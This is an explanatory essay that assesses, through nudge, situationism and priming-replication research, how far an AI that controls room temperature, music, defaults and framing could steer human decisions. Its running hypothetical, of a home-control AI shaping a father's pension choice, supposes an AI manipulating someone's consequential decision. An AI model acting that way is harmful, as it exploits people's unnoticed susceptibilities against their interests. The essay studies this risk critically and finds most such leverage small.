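# How much leverage do trivial environmental details really give an AI over human decisions?

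## What is the claim, and how would leverage be measured?

Psychologists and behavioural economists have studied for decades how much small details of a setting affect people's decisions, such as the temperature of a room, the music in a shop, the order of dishes on a menu or a pre-ticked box on a form. Some famous experiments seemed to show large effects from details that nobody would give as a reason for a decision, but other researchers have since disputed many of these experiments. The dispute now matters in practice because software controls more and more of these details, and an AI system can set them separately for each person.

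Suppose an AI system runs a family's home, and the father sits down at the kitchen screen to choose a pension fund. The system has set the heating to 22 degrees, dimmed the lights and put on slow music. It has also chosen which of five funds to list first, how to word the risk of each, and which one he gets if he just presses "continue". He may notice none of this. Leverage is how much the chance of a particular decision, such as his picking one of the funds, changes when whoever controls these details sets them one way rather than another.

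AIs already run shops on a small scale. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Another AI, called Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A café with so few customers is a poor test of whether an AI can steer them. Still, running the café has not given Mona much influence over whether people come in and buy.

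People tend to confuse two claims about leverage. The strong claim is that trivial details reliably steer important decisions, so whoever controls those details can usually get the decision they want. The weak claim is that trivial details shift averages slightly, so that among ten thousand people choosing a pension fund, a few dozen or a few hundred choose differently. The weak claim could be true of every trivial detail even if the strong claim is false.

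The philosopher Daniel Susser comes close to the strong claim in *Invisible Influence* (2019). Susser starts from the familiar idea that people in a cafeteria tend to take the food at eye level, then asks what would happen if the cafeteria were rearranged for each person. Websites and apps already do something like this, and Susser expects internet-connected household objects to extend it. Because people stop noticing tools they use every day, Susser concludes that this technology leaves them "deeply susceptible to manipulation". The essay gives good examples of attempts at influence, such as a fitness app that places an advertisement for a sleep programme among its health tips. But it doesn't measure how many people these attempts influenced, and the strong claim depends on that number.

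### Three kinds of influence

The kitchen's warmth, dim light and slow music are incidental factors, meaning features of the surroundings that give no reason for or against the decision. Researchers study closely related factors in priming experiments, where they expose people to a word, image or sensation and test whether it affects their later, unrelated behaviour.

The order of the funds, the wording and the preselected fund belong instead to choice architecture, the way someone presents the options, including the effort each one takes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) credits the term to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book also made the word "nudge" popular. A nudge is a change to choice architecture that aims to shift behaviour without removing options or altering incentives much. Many nudges work through the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Others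 rely on a framing effect, a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options in a different but equivalent way. For instance, patients consent to a treatment far more readily when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate.

If the system announces that the offer closes at midnight, or that the father's employer wants the form tonight, it gives him a reason to act, though perhaps a bad one. Much of the classic evidence for situationism, the view that features of the situation explain behaviour better than stable character does, comes from cases like this, with people who were late or who had orders from an authority. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, calculated that these experiments had some of the larger effects in psychology. But because being late is a reason not to stop and help, the size of that effect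 is no evidence about the effect of a thermostat setting, which gives no one a reason to buy a pension.

Choice architecture and reasons overlap. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, review experiments in which students picked courses in a hypothetical scenario with some courses preselected. The preselection worked better when students learned that the university administration had made it, which suggests that they took it as advice. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* supports this. In its experiments, a well-known context effect and a well-known nudge each worked in proportion to how well the cue predicted the outcome people cared about. If defaults work partly as recommendations, an AI that kept recommending bad options would presumably lose influence, at least where people find out soon enough that the advice was bad, but with a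 pension that can take thirty years.

### What makes a decision consequential

A decision is consequential when much depends on it and it is hard to undo. Time to reflect also matters, because it lets a person check a first impulse. Asylum hearings in the United States can combine high stakes, limited recourse and little time. Chen and Loecher (2019), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, note that an applicant may face prison, torture or death on return, and that refusal brings a deportation order that only some applicants can appeal. They also cite an estimate that judges have about seven minutes per case.

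In the asylum case, the stakes are high for the applicant, but the judge who decides may not lean strongly either way. Chen and Loecher argue that irrelevant factors gain influence as the decider's preferences over the relevant ones weaken, so even a high-stakes decision may be vulnerable to irrelevant factors.

 

Small influences work poorly when the decider has a clear preference. De Ridder and colleagues conclude that nudges do not get people to do what they do not want. *The effects of default nudges on promoting approval of welfare cuts* cites an example close to the kitchen thermostat, in which staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, turned the temperature back up after the default in their offices was cut by a large amount. Time to reflect may protect people less than expected, since de Ridder and colleagues also found that nudges' effects did not depend on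 whether people were thinking fast or slowly. That evidence is thin, because by one count they cite, only 24% of 422 nudge interventions looked at when or why the nudge worked.

### Measuring the effect

Leverage is easiest to understand in percentage points. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* reports a case in which automatic enrolment raised new hires' participation in American retirement plans from 49% to 86%, a gain of 37 points.

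Psychologists more often report d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If people in a warm room give £10.50 to charity on average, people in a cool room give £10, and the standard deviation is £5, then d is 0.1. They also use r, a correlation that runs from -1 to 1. Funder and Ozer offer some everyday comparisons: r is about .11 between taking an antihistamine and relief from a runny nose, and .44 between height and weight among American adults. For two groups of equal size, the formula in R Documentation's *d_to_r*, a help page for statistical software, comes to roughly

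$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

so a d of 0.1 is an r of about .05.

Published effects tend to be too large because positive results are published more often than null ones, a pattern called publication bias. If twenty laboratories test a scent and only the one with a positive result publishes, readers see only evidence that the scent works. Funder and Ozer put the average published effect in social psychology at r = .21 and think it is very likely too high for this reason. One check is a close replication, in which a second team repeats the study as exactly as is practical, with the same scent, room and task but new people. In one large project, even the effects that replicated were about half their original size. Brandt, IJzerman and colleagues acknowledge in *The Replication Recipe* that what counts as a convincing replication is less settled.

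An average can also hide heterogeneity, which is real variation in an effect between studies, people or settings. Funder and Ozer cite an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman: a teaching programme that raises grades by a tenth of a point on average might raise them by a full point for one student in ten and do nothing for the rest.

A field experiment on shop music shows how hard leverage is to measure in practice. For six weeks, Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025), in *Background Music in Retail*, assigned slow music to 70 Dutch branches of a beauty chain and fast music to the other 70. Earlier studies that reported higher sales with slow music had used one supermarket, three department stores or a single restaurant. Across the 140 shops, tempo had no statistically significant effect on total turnover. But the margin of error was about 34 index points either way, and the shops'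 weekly turnover was a few hundred points, so the experiment can't rule out a change of several per cent.

Sales to members of the loyalty scheme did rise with slow music. The music may affect members differently from other customers, and the researchers suggest that regular customers browse more. The rise may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested four outcomes and published two. An AI manager would need to know which explanation is right before using the result.

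### The threshold model

A given d does not translate into a fixed number of percentage points. The translation depends on how likely the decision was to begin with, and a simple model shows why. Each person has an inner inclination towards an act, and acts if the inclination passes a cut-off. Inclinations follow a normal curve, with most people near the middle and few at the ends. A push adds d standard deviations to everyone's inclination. If the chance of acting was p₀ before the push, the chance afterwards is

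$$p_1 = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + d\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ runs the same calculation backwards.

An effect of d = 0.1 shifts everyone up by 0.1 standard deviations. If half of people would act anyway, the cut-off for acting is at the middle of the normal curve, and the shift raises the share who act to Φ(0.1), or 54%. If only 5% would act anyway, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The shift reduces that distance to 1.545, which raises the share who act to 6.1%.

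| Chance before the push | Chance after, d = 0.1 | Leverage in points, d = 0.1 | Leverage in points, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 19.1 |
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The push changes the decisions only of people who were already just short of the cut-off. The curve is tallest in the middle, so a cut-off there has the most people near it. Even there, a push of 0.1 standard deviations (d = 0.1) changes the decisions of only 4 people in 100. By the same formula, the enrolment result implies a push of about 1.1 standard deviations, eleven times as large.

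The formula comes from medicine, where doctors want to know how many patients they must treat to get one extra success. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested it on ten trials of antipsychotic drugs with 4,278 patients. For a drug with d = 0.34 against placebo, it gives one extra success per 7.4 patients when 42% would have improved on placebo, and one per 74 when only 1% would have. Its estimates fell within the trials' margins of error in 35 of 36 comparisons, compared with 20 for a rival method that ignores the starting rate. For the rarest outcomes, those margins were so wide that almost any estimate would have fitted. A person's inclination towards a pension fund also can't be measured directly, as symptoms can. When applied to decisions, the formula is therefore a way of converting units, not a tested theory of choice.

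Even the small effects in the table can matter to a seller. If the share of customers who buy rises from 1% to 1.3%, that is 3,000 extra sales per million customers. Funder and Ozer make this case for small effects in general, using the example of a political advertisement that reaches 30 million people. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* objects to a similar argument by other psychologists, because anyone who calls a small effect consequential should provide evidence that it is. Either way, the seller's gain is spread across many customers, and each customer's chance of buying barely changes.

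The same push therefore has most leverage over near-indifferent decisions, where the reasons on each side nearly balance. Even when a population's rate is 50%, its members may not be near-indifferent. Half may be firmly for and half firmly against, with hardly anyone near the cut-off. The normal curve then does not fit the population, and the push moves fewer people than the table implies. The stakes can also be high when someone is indifferent. The father at the kitchen screen may find two funds equally attractive because he has not understood their fees, and a nudge worth four percentage points could then cost him a good part of his pension.

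## Do trivial details override character?

The threshold model assumes that people bring their own inclinations to a decision. In the 1990s several philosophers took up situationism and questioned how steady those inclinations are across situations. They drew on *The Person and the Situation* (1991), in which the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett reviewed experiments on how circumstances change behaviour. If the philosophers were right, a person's caution or honesty would give little protection against someone who controlled their surroundings.

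### The coin in the phone booth

In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin published an experiment on people who used a public telephone. They left a dime in the coin-return slot for some callers and left the slot empty for others. As each caller walked away, an assistant dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, gives the results for the 41 callers:

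| | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Found a dime | 14 | 2 |
| Found nothing | 1 | 24 |

Of the callers who found a dime, 88% helped, against 4% of the others. In the threshold model, that difference requires a push of about 2.9 standard deviations, more than two and a half times the push from automatic pension enrolment. The equivalent correlation is about .85, nearly twice the correlation between height and weight. Chance would almost never produce a difference this large, but a flaw in the procedure could. For instance, an assistant who knew which callers had found a coin might unintentionally drop the papers more conspicuously in front of them.

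A paper by other psychologists, *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), called the increase in helpfulness "massive" and important "if replicated". Several attempts to replicate it failed. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) reports two field studies in which people who had received an unearned reward were no more likely to help someone afterwards. Blevins and Murphy ran another phone booth study and also found no effect. In *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, a follow-up by Levin and Isen, people who found a dime more often posted a letter that someone seemed to have lost. Weyant and Clark repeated that study in *Dimes and Helping* (1976) and found no such difference.

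Posting a letter is a different kind of help from picking up papers, so Weyant and Clark's result is not a close replication of the 1972 experiment. A good mood may still make people slightly more helpful. But if finding a coin really made people 2.9 standard deviations more helpful, some of that effect should have appeared with a lost letter too. Doris nonetheless opened with the coin experiment in 1998, more than twenty years after these failures, and it became one of the best-known examples in the philosophical debate.

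### The hurried seminarians

The other experiment that philosophers cite most often has a different design and weakness. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. The students first filled in questionnaires about the kind of religious person they were. At a second session, each prepared a short talk on an assigned topic, either careers for seminary graduates or the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have walked past.

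An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk. The assistant told some they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. As the student passed, the man coughed twice and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help (5 of 8), compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over (10 of 22) and 10% of those who were late (1 of 10). The groups were uneven because a mistake in the random assignment put too many people in the middle one. The famous contrast between 63% and 10% therefore comes from 18 students. If two of the five unhurried helpers had not helped, the gap would have been about 28 points instead of 53.

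In the experiment, 53% of the students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of those with the careers topic. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students it could easily be real. The result is therefore weak support for the popular claim that thinking about the parable makes no difference. The sample of 40 was also too small to rule out a link between religiosity and helping, since the correlations lay between -.03 and .06 with a margin of error of about .3 either way. All the participants had chosen to train at a seminary, so they may have differed less from one another than a random group of adults. The questionnaires also asked about types of religiosity, such as religion as a search for meaning, and did not try to measure compassion.

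The two experiments also differ in what they changed. The coin is incidental, while being late is a reason to keep walking, though a poor one when someone may be ill. Darley and Batson point out that the students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, and write that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop."

That explanation fits the students who arrived looking anxious after passing the man, but it fits others less well. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students recalled the man as possibly in need of help, but many had not worked this out as they passed him. Hurry seems to have reduced what they took in. An urgent message could give the father choosing a pension fund a reason to finish tonight and also make him less likely to notice the fees.

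### From the experiments to character

Doris asks readers to imagine two callers leaving the phone booth. Jeff is a greedy property dealer, and Nina is a political activist who takes in stray cats. Most people would expect Nina to pick up the papers and Jeff to walk past. On Isen and Levin's figures, however, Jeff will probably help if he has found a dime, and Nina probably won't if she hasn't. The general argument has five steps:

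1. To call someone compassionate, in the sense that Aristotle and his modern followers give the word, is to expect compassionate behaviour from them in many different situations, including difficult ones.
2. When psychologists observe the same people in different situations, how someone behaves in one situation is a poor guide to how they behave in the next.
3. Changing the situation, sometimes in a minor way, changes what most people do.
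4. The steadiness we see in friends and colleagues may come from the fact that we keep meeting them in similar situations.
5. So few people have the broad, reliable traits that step 1 describes.

For the second step, Doris cites research on honesty. Participants thought that if one person behaved more honestly than another on one occasion, there was about an 80% chance that the same person would be more honest the next time. That estimate implies a correlation of .81 between the two occasions, but the measured correlation was .23, which makes the chance less than 60%. The gap was wider for outgoing behaviour, with an estimated correlation of .92 and a measured one of .08.

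Doris's view leaves room for personality. Someone may have many narrow, stable dispositions, such as being helpful after finding a dime, alongside much less admirable ones. Doris advises people to trust character less and choose situations more carefully. For example, a married person who means to stay faithful should decline a candlelit dinner with a flirtatious colleague while their spouse is away.

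The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further, writing in the abstract of a 1999 paper (reproduced on PhilArchive) that there is "no evidence" that people have character traits in the relevant sense. He attributes the belief in traits to the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), a reply to Harman, notes that his main evidence was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram's volunteers thought they were giving another participant electric shocks as part of a study of learning. In the best-known version, 26 out of 40 went on to the maximum of 450 volts. When Milgram described the set-up to other people, none predicted going past 300 volts themselves, and they expected at most 1 or 2% of others to reach the maximum.

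Those predictions show that people badly underestimate some situations, but traits can exist even if people overestimate them. A correlation of .23 is weak, but it isn't zero. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, also doubts that the error is as widespread in everyday judgements of people as it seems to be in the laboratory, and argues that the laboratory results have other explanations.

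A larger problem is that the argument about character does not establish the strong claim about leverage. With a correlation of .23, a person's honesty on one occasion accounts for about 5% of the variation in honesty on the next. The other 95% includes the effects of what the person stands to gain, who is watching, and what they promised someone that morning, as well as measurement error and any effect of smells, coins and thermostats. Character could therefore be a poor guide to single acts even if trivial details had no effect.

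### Why acting without a reason is worse

Warmke (2022), in *Responsibility and Situationism*, distinguishes two waves of situationist argument. Philosophers in the first wave doubted that people have broad character traits. Those in the second doubt that people are usually free and responsible when they act, and their case depends heavily on details like the coin.

Warmke describes several experiments on whether small details of a situation affect how often people help. In one, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping centre to change a dollar bill. Near a clothing shop, 22% of men and 17% of women did so, compared with 45% of men and 61% of women near a shop selling cinnamon rolls or cookies. In another, an assistant wearing a cast dropped some books while getting out of a car. With normal background noise, 80% of people helped, but only 16% did when a loud lawnmower was running.

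These results are surprising because the smell of cookies is no reason to give someone change. A person who keeps a lost wallet because they want the money acts badly, but they still act for a reason. If their honesty depends on a smell they never noticed, the usual account of why they acted is wrong, and most ethical theories rely on that account. Badhwar, in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, points out that if people mostly act for no reason, or for the wrong one, almost every ethical theory needs revision, including those in which virtue plays little part.

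The distinction also affects how much power an AI system could have over the people around it. If it can influence them only by giving them reasons, even misleading ones, they can notice, check and dispute what it tells them. They lose that protection if a smell influences them just as well, because a smell makes no claim they could dispute.

The smell and noise experiments are weaker evidence for this second possibility than they seem. A roaring lawnmower is unpleasant, so people have a reason to get away from it. People who walk past a bakery may also already differ from people who walk past a clothes shop in their mood or in whether they are carrying change. Warmke also holds that the experiments, though unflattering, do not show that situations generally destroy people's capacity to respond to reasons.

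### Replies from the defenders of character

Some defenders of virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character at the centre of morality, answer that virtue is rare. Aristotle's courageous or compassionate person is an ideal, they argue, so it is unsurprising that most seminarians in a hurry fall short of it. Doris accepts that no experiment could rule out a few truly virtuous people, but replies that the theory then loses much of its appeal, because it no longer describes a character that ordinary people could hope to develop. Rare virtue would also do little to limit leverage, since a few resistant customers would hardly matter to a shop that could steer nearly all the others.

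Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that many of the experiments did not test the traits they were meant to test. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings can temporarily stop people from recognising a moral reason or acting on it. A compassionate person in Milgram's laboratory may therefore still be compassionate, just as a good swimmer with cramp is still a good swimmer. This is a plausible account of Milgram's volunteers, many of whom were visibly distressed, and of the students who barely noticed the man in the alley. It does not explain the phone booth experiment, because papers on the ground are neither stressful nor confusing. It also allows that someone could gain leverage over a decision by making it rushed and confusing, which would weaken the influence of the traits that would otherwise guide it, though this is a much bigger intervention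 than warming a room.

A more technical reply is that single acts understate traits, just as a single exam question understates how much a student knows. Suppose any two honest or dishonest acts by the same person correlate at r. If researchers average k acts and compare them with the average of another k, a standard formula from test theory gives the correlation between the averages:

$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

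With the honesty figure of .23 and 20 acts in each set, the correlation rises to about .86. The formula assumes that all pairs of acts are equally related, which is only roughly true of real behaviour. Still, it shows how character can be very useful for predicting how someone will behave over a year, even if it is nearly useless for predicting what they will do this afternoon.

Doris replies that virtue requires more than a good average, and quotes the psychologist Seymour Epstein, an advocate of averaging, as saying that predicting particular acts is "usually hopeless". Alfano adds in *Epistemic Situationism* that some virtues allow hardly any lapses. Alfano also cites a study of children at a summer camp, whose behaviour had consistency coefficients from .19 for friendliness to .47 for verbal aggression. These are higher than many earlier figures but still too low to predict what a child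 will do next.

Averaging protects people from outside influence more when they make a decision repeatedly. Saving involves hundreds of choices, so a nudge that affects one of them will make little difference overall. But someone may choose a pension fund only once, and even a careful person can be careless when making that choice.

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel dismissed broad traits partly because their correlations with behaviour rarely exceeded .30 to .40. David Funder and Daniel Ozer answered the situationists in 1983 by converting the results of several classic situational experiments into correlations, which turned out to be about the same size. Milgram's came to around .40. Darley and Batson's own figure for hurry and helping was similar in size, at -.37.

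So if .40 is too small for traits to matter, it is also too small for situations to matter. A better conclusion is that neither is small. A correlation of .40 corresponds to a d of about 0.87, which in the threshold model raises a 50% chance of acting to 81%. But the experiments behind these figures involved an authority giving orders, an apparent emergency or a pressing appointment. The .85 for the coin is more than twice as large. It would be strange if a dime influenced people more than a scientist telling them to continue, which is a further reason to distrust the phone-booth result.

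Comparing the two kinds of correlation also has limits, because an experimenter chooses how strong the situational push will be but doesn't set the spread of personalities among the volunteers in the same way. Milgram, for example, could have made the push weaker or stronger. Strong situations also don't erase personality altogether. Alfano cites a later experiment modelled on Milgram's in which more agreeable and more conscientious people were more willing to give the shocks, the opposite of what defenders of virtue would have hoped.

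### Which situations explain behaviour?

In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano blames both sides of the debate. He says critics of virtue, including himself in an earlier book, relied on a biased selection of experiments. The most troubling experiments, in which details that give no reason to act differently seemed to outweigh personality, have replicated worst. Many defenders revised their idea of virtue until no experiment could count against it, instead of pointing out these problems. Alfano compares this to the "God of the gaps", the habit of invoking God to explain whatever science has not yet explained.

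The case against the critics allows that some situational effects remain. In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano reports that social effects, such as conforming to a group, seem to hold up but are weaker than researchers first thought. Mood effects are harder to reproduce, and attempts to repeat experiments on bodily metaphors, such as physical warmth making people socially warmer, almost always fail. The coin experiment belongs with the mood effects, since the usual explanation is that the dime puts people in a good mood.

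Alfano then turns to a 2014 study by John Rauthmann and colleagues, who described situations along eight dimensions. These cover whether there is a job to do, a chance to show intelligence, a threat of blame, a potential romantic partner, something enjoyable, something unpleasant or worrying, an opportunity to deceive, and company. According to Alfano, the eight dimensions account for 24 to 74% of the variance in people's behaviour, compared with 3 to 18% for the main personality traits. All eight can give people reasons to act, as when a job needs doing or a threat of blame makes it sensible to be careful. So the situation could matter more than personality even if people aren't controlled by details that give them no reason to act.

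The percentages call for caution. Alfano says that situations explain about twice as much as traits, but the ranges show a larger gap. The low end for situations is eight times the low end for traits, and the high end is about four times as high. The comparison also favors situations because it uses eight dimensions for them and only five traits, and adding predictors to a statistical model nearly always raises the share of variance it explains in the same data.

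A bigger problem is that some of the definitions, as Alfano lists them, include part of the behaviour they are used to predict, so they will naturally predict it well. The dimension for romantic partners applies when someone adjusts their behaviour because such a partner is present, and the one for blame applies when someone reacts to being blamed. The numbers would be inflated further if the same people rated both the situation and their own behaviour in it, since someone who remembers a party as fun will probably also remember being talkative.

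The timing of the measurements also favours situations, because a personality questionnaire describes how someone usually is, while a rating of the situation describes the moment in which they acted. Traits would do better at explaining a year's average behaviour, for the reason the averaging formula gives. People also choose many of their situations. An outgoing person goes to more parties, so some of the variance that seems to come from the party is due to the person's personality.

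Funder and Ozer's correlations of .30 to .40 explain 9 to 16% of the variance, far below most of Rauthmann's range for situations. The two results need not conflict, because each classic experiment changed one feature of a situation, while Rauthmann's dimensions describe much of what distinguishes a funeral from a job interview or a night out. Changing the lights and music can't turn one of these into another. Even if situations explained 74% of behaviour, that figure wouldn't measure the leverage of a person or an AI who could change only small parts of them.

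The eight dimensions also don't separate reasons from incidental factors perfectly. Enjoyment is one of the dimensions, and a comfortable room makes a situation more enjoyable. But a comfortable kitchen gives the father a reason to stay there, not a reason to prefer one fund to another. It could affect his choice of fund only through his mood, and mood effects are among those that researchers have found hard to reproduce.

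*Social Psychology’s Empty-Self Metaphor and the Replication Crisis*, a 2026 paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, extends the criticism from particular experiments to the view of people behind them. It traces situationism and several other theories to the idea that the self is an empty vessel that the situation fills. If people had so few lasting motives, one would expect a word or a warm cup to change what they do. The paper accepts that research on situations has produced important insights, but presents preliminary evidence that studies based on the empty-self idea are far less likely to replicate than others.

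If that evidence holds up, it has at least two possible explanations. Lasting motives may block most small influences, as the paper's view suggests. Or psychologists who held the empty-self view may have tested more unlikely ideas, which produce more false positives whatever the self is like. The comparison also depends on which studies count as assuming an empty self, which is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who already knows that a priming experiment failed may be more likely to see that assumption in it.

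## Did the experiments on priming and ambient cues survive replication?

Much of the evidence that trivial details can steer people comes from priming experiments. These build on semantic priming, a well-established effect in word recognition. Someone who has just read "nurse" recognises the word "doctor" faster than someone who has just read "cat". Psychologists explain this by links in memory between related concepts. Activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it, which makes them easier to recognise.

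In the 1990s some social psychologists went further and proposed that an active concept also guides behaviour, so that reading about old age makes people act a little older. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, call this social priming and cite a 1998 experiment in which people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans". The good evidence for semantic priming does not support this further claim. Recognising a word faster would not change which pension fund anyone picks, so priming would give an AI leverage over decisions only if social priming is real.

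### Old age and walking speed

In 1996 John Bargh and two colleagues gave students scrambled sentences to put in order. For one group, several sentences contained words related to old age. The researchers then timed the students with a stopwatch as they walked down a corridor, and the group that had read the old-age words walked more slowly. The team ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a 2026 reassessment of this research, puts the effects at d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. The first is almost as large as the effect of automatic pension enrolment.

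In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated Bargh's study in Belgium with more students and a more objective way of timing them, and found no slowing. In a second version, they led some experimenters to expect primed students to walk slowly and others to expect them to walk fast. The primed students slowed down only when the experimenter expected it, and the stopwatch times followed the experimenters' expectations even more closely than the objective times did. An experimenter's expectations can therefore produce a result like Bargh's.

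Bargh answered that neither the experimenter nor the timekeeper in the 1996 study had known which words each student had read. If that is right, the experimenters' expectations probably don't explain the original result, but this doesn't explain why Doyen's larger study failed to reproduce it. Bargh suggested that Doyen had used so many old-age words that students noticed the theme, and that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen's team had surveyed 80 people about what they associated with old age before choosing the words, while Bargh's team had never checked whether their own students linked it with slowness. Doyen's team later ran another replication to meet Bargh's objections, and it also failed to reproduce the effect.

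Replication Index points out that a Dutch team had compared the same two conditions in 1998, before Doyen's failed replication, and got effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. The team attributed the weak result to a judgement task between the reading and the walk, and its paper became known for a different finding.

The reassessment also pools 15 tests from 2012 or earlier and corrects for publication bias. The average d is 0.42, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.71. If 0.42 were right, an experiment with 30 students would detect the effect about one time in five, and two such experiments would both detect it about one time in 25. So either Bargh's team was lucky or something in their set-up inflated the effect. Even 0.42 may be too high, since several researchers have mentioned failed attempts they never published.

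### Seventy replications

A single experiment can fail for reasons specific to it, so Mac Giolla and colleagues searched for close replications across the field. They found 70 replications of 49 original findings. The replications had about 30,000 participants, compared with about 3,000 in the originals. In 94% of the replications, the effect was smaller than in the original, and only 17% produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The average effect size (d) was 0.72 in the originals and 0.14 in the replications.

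Almost all of what remained came from replications in which at least one of the original authors took part:

| | With an original author | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Replications | 18 | 52 |
| Significant in the original direction | 12 | 0 |
| Average d | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.23 to 0.58 | -0.03 to 0.03 |

Even an effect of 0.03, the top of the independent range, would raise a 50% chance of some decision to only about 51% in the threshold model. Zero successes in 52 tests is plausible if none of the effects exist. About one test in 40 would then come out significant in the original direction by luck, so 52 tests would produce no successes about a quarter of the time.

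Some defenders of priming argue that the original researchers find effects that independent teams don't because they know how to bring out a delicate effect. But more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. Others argue that priming depends on context and that the replicators unknowingly changed something important. This could explain a few failures. But if it explained most of them, we would expect results to differ between laboratories, because some teams would happen to get the conditions right. The independent results varied no more than they would by chance.

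Replicators may also have chosen findings they already distrusted. Knowing how often social science replicates in general helps us judge how much this could matter. The best figures come from SCORE, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About half succeeded (55% of the claims and 49% of the papers), and the median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. In the threshold model, the original effect would raise a 50% chance of acting to about 70%, and the replicated effect would raise it to 58%.

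Sceptical replicators could have picked out the weakest priming studies, because people are also fairly good at guessing which findings will fail. Forecasters in the same project were right 76 to 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). But if replicators had tested only findings they expected to fail, and had been right about three-quarters of the time, about eight of the 35 findings that independent teams tested should have held up, and none did.

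This comparison is rough, because the SCORE teams used samples large enough to detect the original effects almost every time, while many of the priming replications were small and could have missed a real but modest effect. But many small studies of a real effect would still have a positive average, and the average across the priming replications was almost exactly zero.

The remaining explanation is the way the original teams ran and reported their studies. In a preregistered study, researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to report only the results that suit them. Of the 27 preregistered replications, 1 succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. The successful replications also tended to be smaller, with a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for the rest. A real effect should show up more often in larger samples,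 but selective reporting produces more successes in small ones, where flukes are more common. Selective reporting, perhaps combined with experimenters' expectations, is the most likely explanation for the split, although nobody has shown this study by study.

### Hostile words under favourable conditions

In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer reported that people who had just read hostile phrases rated a man in a story about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. When 26 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 paper, the difference was 0.07 points. Critics objected that the new participants had sat in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, while the original ones had worked in a laboratory in groups of four to eight.

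McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tried to remove every such objection in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021). Twenty-nine laboratories each ran two versions of the experiment in a laboratory setting. One version used the standard phrases and story. For the other, each laboratory wrote its own and tried them out on local people first, in case the standard ones no longer worked or did not suit the culture. In both versions, participants in the hostile group unscrambled 30 sentences, 24 of which described aggressive acts. The researchers also included simple checks with a predictable outcome to tell whether participants were reading the instructions.

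The standard version gave d = 0.09 and the local versions gave d = 0.05, and neither differed significantly from zero. Even with more than 2,000 people in each, the margin of error for the standard version extended up to d = 0.22, so a small effect remains possible. But this was an easy test for priming, because participants rated a fictional stranger straight after reading the phrases and had no stake in the answer or strong opinion to overcome. If hostile words barely affect that rating, they are unlikely to affect a decision that someone cares about.

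### What defenders of priming say

The main evidence that priming effects are real is a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, who pooled published and unpublished studies and concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon" even after several corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is reliable when nobody knows how much selective reporting took place. The preregistered studies in the meta-analysis, most of which were replications, support their objection, since the average effect in those studies was close to zero (d = 0.02), according to Replication Index.

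Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, concede that priming has had "essentially zero success" in more than a dozen multi-laboratory projects, but they think the projects are partly to blame. A researcher in one of thirty laboratories, whose paper a journal may already have accepted, has more reason to finish quickly than someone testing a new idea, and less reason to make sure that participants understand the task and care about it. Baumeister and his co-authors found that multi-laboratory projects often threw out 20 to 40% of their data, typically because participants had failed attention checks or made too many errors. In quite a few projects the manipulation itself had failed. A study that tries to make people sad but fails can't show whether sadness affects behaviour.

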